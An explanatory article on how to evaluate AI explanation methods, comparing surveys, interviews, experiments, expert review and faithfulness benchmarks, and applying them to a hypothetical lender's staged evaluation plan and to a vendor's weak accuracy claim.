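Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing individual heatmaps, but only about two people on average judged each pairing of photograph and heatmap. With two judges, the "human accuracy" for a heatmap can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a good metric will correlate weakly with it. They also calculated the correlations only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results show whether the metrics predict agreement with correct outputs, but not whether they predict error recovery.

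Small samples are a good reason to distrust the claim that metrics are unrelated to usefulness, but they don't explain the reversal in the food experiments well, because those results were statistically significant and the researchers repeated the experiments.

### What expert reviewers would add

None of these five comparisons had experts review the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 11 machine-learning researchers, but only as users of the explanations. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. With groups this small, these scores show at most that knowing how heatmaps work doesn't guarantee good results with them.

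The gap matters because comparison with expert knowledge was the most common check among the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. If expert judgement predicts usefulness no better than deletion does, many of these practitioners are relying on the wrong check.

The hypothetical lender could find out by deliberately damaging some of its attributions, for example by moving most of the debts' score to income. It would then know which explanations were less faithful. Analysts would review sound and damaged attributions without knowing which were which, a program would score them, and officers would decide applications with a sound attribution, a damaged one or none. The pattern of results would help to identify the reason for any disagreement:

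| Metrics | Analysts | Officers | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall | Scores stay the same | Decide worse | Analysts are judging plausibility |
| Scores fall | Scores fall | Decide equally well | Officers aren't using the attributions, or don't need them |
| Scores stay the same | Scores fall | Decide worse | The metric is missing something that matters |

Analysts could also write down what each explanation lacks. A metric can't show that an attribution repeats what every officer already knows, or that it identifies a factor without showing what was wrong with that factor.

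Including experts makes it harder to isolate the effect of faithfulness. The curve experiment isolated it because nobody had any prior knowledge to rely on, but this also meant that experts had nothing to judge. Loan files give experts something to judge, but loan officers can also reach the right decision without the explanation. The comparison therefore needs the group that sees no attribution.

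The other obstacle is experts' limited time. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study of explanations with fraud analysts that was hard to fit around the analysts' daily work. The researchers began their next project, on matching scientific papers with reviewers, with a simplified task and stand-in users. This saves experts' time, but the food experiments show that a simplified task can miss the difference that matters, and then the experts never get to test it.

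## Choosing the methods and putting them in order

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide which tests to run and in what order. The five methods are suited to different questions and take very different amounts of time and money. The times below are rough estimates for a small study.

| Method | Question it answers | What it can't show | Cost and time | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
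| Survey | How do people feel about the explanation? | Whether they decide better with it | Low; days | High ratings for any fluent or reassuring text |
| Interviews | How do people read it, and what do they miss? | How common a problem is | Moderate; weeks, mostly for analysis | Leading questions and polite answers |
| Experiment | Do people do the task better with it? | Why, unless there are suitable comparison groups | Low with crowd workers, high with professionals; weeks to months | No group that sees only the AI's output, or too few people |
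| Expert review | Does the content make sense and fit the case? | Whether the reasons are the model's own | Moderate; one or two weeks if experts are free | Approval of plausible but unfaithful explanations |
| Benchmark | Does the explanation reflect the model? | Whether anyone benefits | Computing and an engineer's time; days to weeks | A metric that tests a different claim from the one that matters |

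An explanation can do well on quality and badly on trust or accuracy, so each needs its own verdict. The methods also differ in how much evidence they give about each:

| Method | Quality of the explanation | Trust in the system | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Weak: only how clear it seems | Good for what people say | Very weak |
| Interviews | Good for misreadings and gaps | Good for people's reasons | Weak |
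| Experiment | Indirect | Good for reliance | Strong |
| Expert review | Good for errors of content, weak for faithfulness | None, unless the experts are the users | Weak, unless the experts do the real task |
| Benchmark | Good for faithfulness, weak for clarity | None | None |

The table lists reliance under trust because reliance is the closest thing to trust that an experiment can observe. But an officer in a hurry may rely on a model they distrust.

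### What the studies cost

Hiring crowd workers is cheap. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, recruited 288 people online to decide on loan applications. Each received £2.70 for about 18 minutes, plus 12 pence for every correct decision out of eight, for a total of between £780 and £1,050 across all participants. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) recruited 200 people and followed the UK minimum wage, then £10.42 an hour. At that rate, 17 minutes from each person would cost about £590 in total. All the user studies in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) together cost about $2,500, including recruitment platform fees. None of these sums includes the researchers' salaries.

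Interviews require staff time more than any other resource. Mansi and colleagues conducted 14 interviews, which lasted 72 minutes on average, or about 17 hours in total. They also ran two rounds of pilots beforehand and coded 737 quotations afterwards, 160 of which a second person coded independently.

Benchmarks need no participants, so they can be very large. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics and published 378,000 scores. It also warns of a high risk that conflicting metrics will produce unreliable rankings, a problem that more scores of the same kind won't fix.

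### A sequence with stopping rules

People often choose explanation methods for convenience. Of the 34 users of such methods surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% had picked theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47.1% because it was popular, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. An evaluator should therefore be prepared to reject every candidate. The following order puts cheap grounds for rejection first:

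1. Estimate the room for improvement. This needs only past cases and may make the other steps unnecessary. Stop if the largest possible gain is worth less than the explanations would cost to run.
2. Reject unfaithful explanations with a benchmark. Users can rarely tell that an explanation is unfaithful, so later steps may not reveal it. Drop any method that does no better than a fixed or random explanation, or that misses an influence planted in the model. Stop if none is left.
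3. Have experts look for errors of content, such as a misquoted salary, which most metrics would miss. Send the explanations back for repair until a fresh sample contains no serious errors.
4. Interview a few users while they work with the explanation. If they misread the display, an experiment would only measure the misreading. Stop interviewing when a round reveals no new serious problem, and abandon the display if two redesigns don't help.
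5. Run the experiment, with a short survey at the end. It comes late because it costs the most, and it is the only step that measures usefulness directly. Fix the number of participants in advance, and reject the explanation if the results rule out a worthwhile gain.
6. Monitor the explanation after release, because the model, the users and the cases will all change. Withdraw it if it fails a repeat of the benchmark or if people start accepting more wrong outputs.

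Two papers support running the benchmark before any tests with people. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where about twenty researchers worked on reusable study designs. They argue that an explanation should be technically sound before anyone studies how people respond to it. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, add the practical point that a researcher can calculate another metric afterwards with little effort, but can't easily repeat a user study with a revised design.

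Evaluators should use the benchmark only to eliminate explanation methods, though, not to choose the best one. Metrics have predicted usefulness poorly, so the method with the second-best deletion score may well help officers most.

### When to change the order

Debugging calls for the biggest change. An engineer wants to see odd explanations because they can expose a faulty model, as the word "Posting" did in the newsgroup classifier. A review that removed implausible explanations would remove the most useful ones. Users' satisfaction matters little in debugging. After checking faithfulness, the evaluator should go straight to an experiment in which some engineers correct a faulty model with explanations and others without, as Stumpf and colleagues recommend.

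For an audit, Stumpf and colleagues drop joint performance and reliance from the list of measures. They keep faithfulness, stability, the auditor's actual understanding, and coverage, meaning how many of the model's cases the explanations deal with. They also include the auditor's trust in the system, which seems a mistake because a useful explanation can lower trust. For example, an auditor who learns from an explanation that a model penalises certain postcodes should trust the model less.

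When no cases have known outcomes, an experiment can't score participants' decisions. It can still use forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output, because that output is always available. A missing ground truth for the explanation is easier to deal with, because the evaluator can plant a known influence in a copy of the model.

If experts are scarce, their time is better spent on the real task in step 5 than on rating explanations in step 3. Lay people can check the charts beforehand, but they shouldn't choose between explanations on the experts' behalf.

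Interviews should come first when nobody knows what users would do with an explanation. The catalogue by Mansi and colleagues links 12 categories of information to the actions people want to take with that information. Designers can use it to specify what each part of an explanation should lead someone to do, then check whether anyone does it.

### How far metrics may replace people

Everyone in this debate accepts user studies, but they disagree about when results from an earlier study make a new one unnecessary.

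Moshkovitz and colleagues would allow a metric to stand in for people on one task, once researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do that task. They call this task-grounded objective evaluation. Suppose the hypothetical lender found that officers overrode more wrong flags whenever an attribution's deletion score improved. It could then use deletion scores to choose between later versions of the attribution. But Moshkovitz and colleagues say such metrics "cannot fully replace" tests with people.

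A metric is meant to replace user studies, but validating it requires user studies of many different explanations. That effort could be worthwhile for a software company that adjusts its explanations every month. A lender that chooses one explanation every few years would do better to test that explanation on its loan officers.

Sokol and Vogt divide an explanation system into three parts: the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the text or chart that presents it, and the way the system communicates with the user. As in software engineering, they want to test each part separately, then the parts together, and finally the whole system with users. At the lender, this would mean checking the SHAP scores, then whether officers can read the bar chart, and then whether they lend better with it. If the last test failed, the lender would have some idea which part was at fault. Testing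 only the whole system can also miss an explanation that is effective but incorrect, which is dangerous and therefore worse than the wasted effort of a correct but ineffective one.

A new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation needs no new user study if people will see almost no difference. For example, if the lender finds a faster way to calculate nearly the same SHAP scores and leaves the chart alone, checking the scores is enough. Sokol and Vogt also conclude that new algorithms for familiar types, such as counterfactuals, need no new user study in general, because researchers have already tested those types on people. That conclusion is too broad, since they themselves warn that results from user studies often don't carry over to other settings, and the participants in Cau and Spano's loan experiment found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions.

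The Dagstuhl seminar kept people central to evaluation and tried to make user studies easier to set up. In one of its designs, nurses decide which patient gets the only free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. Some also see an explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong rankings. A lender could use almost the same design.

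The other designs need more care. In one, medical experts correct a model's labels on 20 images. Only three of the labels are wrong, because more errors might destroy the experts' trust. With three errors, each expert can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on error recovery, so the study needs many experts. Another design, on the fairness of a hiring system, relies heavily on questionnaires about how fair the system seems, so a misleading explanation could score very well.

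Reusing a study design reduces planning, but the new study still needs just as many participants. An old result can replace a new test only if the users and the task are the same and the explanation looks nearly the same to those users.

### The lender's evaluation plan

Suppose the hypothetical lender's officers receive 20,000 applications a year, a good loan earns 400 euros, and explanations would cost 80,000 euros a year to run. An average gain of 4 euros per application, or 0.01 of what a good loan earns, would then cover the cost.

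Officers who see the flag score 0.38, while declining every flagged application would score 0.50. The lender should therefore start by telling officers to decline flagged applications unless the file contains a specific reason not to. This instruction costs almost nothing. Even if officers followed it perfectly, they would score 0.06 below the ceiling of 0.56. Closing that gap is worth up to 480,000 euros a year, so explanations are still worth testing. All officers should get the instruction, with or without explanations, so that the lender can test whether explanations help them find the flags they should override.

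| When | Step | People and material | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Room for improvement | Past loans with known outcomes | More than 0.01 remains after the instruction |
| Weeks 2–3 | Benchmark | SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals on 1,000 applications | Attributions beat the fixed list and find a planted branch code; counterfactuals change the flag when the model is rerun |
| Week 4 | Expert review | 3 analysts, each reading the same 80 real explanations and 20 with planted errors | The analysts together catch at least 15 planted errors and find no factual error in the other 80 |
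| Weeks 5–6 | Interviews | 6 officers, in two rounds of three | Nobody in the second round misreads what a factor did to the risk |
| Weeks 7–10 | Experiment and survey | 24 officers, each judging 40 applications with the best remaining explanation and 40 without | The results don't rule out a gain of 0.01, and error recovery falls by no more than 10 points |
| Week 11 | Decision on release | Results of all the steps | The conflict rules below allow it |
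| Following year | Live trial | 20,000 applications, a random half with explanations | The gain exceeds 0.01 |

Even if the analysts find no factual error in 80 explanations, the true error rate could be almost 4%, so the officers should have an easy way to report errors later. The six officers interviewed will know the explanation before the experiment starts. The lender has only 24 officers, so it needs to include these six, but it should check whether the result changes without them.

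At six minutes per application, the experiment takes eight hours of each officer's time, or 192 hours in all. At a hypothetical 50 euros an hour, that costs 9,600 euros, about ten times what Cau and Spano paid 288 crowd workers. The reviews and interviews take about 22 hours of the analysts' and officers' time, so they are worth doing if they prevent one failed experiment.

The 40 applications in each condition should have the model's usual mix of outputs: 12 flags, six of them wrong, and 28 applications without a flag, two of which ended in default. The eight wrong outputs give 192 decisions with explanations and 192 without. Every application should appear in both conditions, but different officers should see it in each.

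The experiment can detect a large change in error recovery, but it is too small to settle whether profit improves. With 960 decisions in each condition, the margin of error on profit is about 0.10 per application, which is more than the available gain of 0.06. A year of live applications would reduce the margin to about 0.03. In the live trial, the lender also doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, because a refusal earns zero either way. Loans take years to repay, so full profits won't be known for years, and the lender should treat missed payments in the first few months as an early warning.

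But the live trial can't replace the experiment, because it doesn't show how many flags officers wrongly accepted. To measure this, the lender should give each officer 20 old applications with known outcomes every six months. This is better than approving 100 flagged applications at random, which would cost about 40,000 euros and leave some borrowers with debts they couldn't repay. The lender should also repeat the benchmark after every change to the model. Waiting for complaints isn't enough because, as Stumpf and colleagues note, people harmed by discrimination often don't realise it.

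Before week 2, the lender should write down what it will do if the results conflict:

- An explanation that fails the benchmark is out, even if analysts and officers like it. If it still points officers to useful pages, the lender can test it as a reading guide, but must not present it as the model's reasons.
- If officers prefer one explanation and decide better with another, the second one wins. Preference only breaks ties.
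- If profit rises but more good applicants are refused, the lender checks who they are before going further. A rise concentrated in one postcode stops the release.
- If the experiment and the live trial disagree, the live trial decides the question of profit and the experiment decides the question of error recovery.

The second rule would have mattered in the loan experiment by Cau and Spano. Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. In the planned test of accuracy, neither type of explanation met the study's strict threshold for significance, but a later analysis suggested that counterfactuals improved decisions. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals made people rely on the AI more when it was right. But their coefficients, read in the usual way, suggest that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI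 was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. That would be a gain in error recovery, which is what the lender wants.

The study would be a poor reason to adopt counterfactuals straight away, because each participant saw the same three wrong outputs, few had any experience of lending, and the baseline was a group without AI. But a lender that relied on the ratings would have dropped counterfactuals, whereas one that followed the second rule would keep considering them and display them more clearly.

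### Reading someone else's claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for research papers: a precise goal, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a real application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Judging usefulness also requires knowing what people would have had instead of the explanation and what they did when the AI was wrong.

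Suppose a software vendor tells the lender that its explanations make lending decisions 24% more accurate and that 90% of users trust the AI more. In the vendor's study, also hypothetical, 20 business students judged ten old loan applications with the AI and its explanations, and 20 others judged the same applications without either. The first group was right 62% of the time and the second 50%.

| Question | Answer for the vendor's claim |
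|---|---|
| Who does what better? | Students judging old applications. The claim is about professional lending. |
| Better than with what? | With no AI at all. The AI's answers could account for the whole gain. |
| What happened when the AI was wrong? | Nobody knows, because it was right about all ten applications. Copying it would have scored 100%. |
| Do the explanations reflect the model? | The vendor shows one sensible-looking chart and no test. |
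| How certain is the result? | The gain is 12 percentage points. If scores vary as much as the lender's officers' do, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 21. |
| What result would have refuted the claim? | None was specified in advance, and the vendor reports only one of the six ratings it collected. |

The vendor has shown only that students did better with an AI that was always right than with no AI. The lender should ask for a comparison between people who see the explanations and people who see only the AI's answer, on a set of applications that includes some the AI got wrong. If the vendor doesn't have one, the lender can still test the product under its own plan, starting with the benchmark in week 2.
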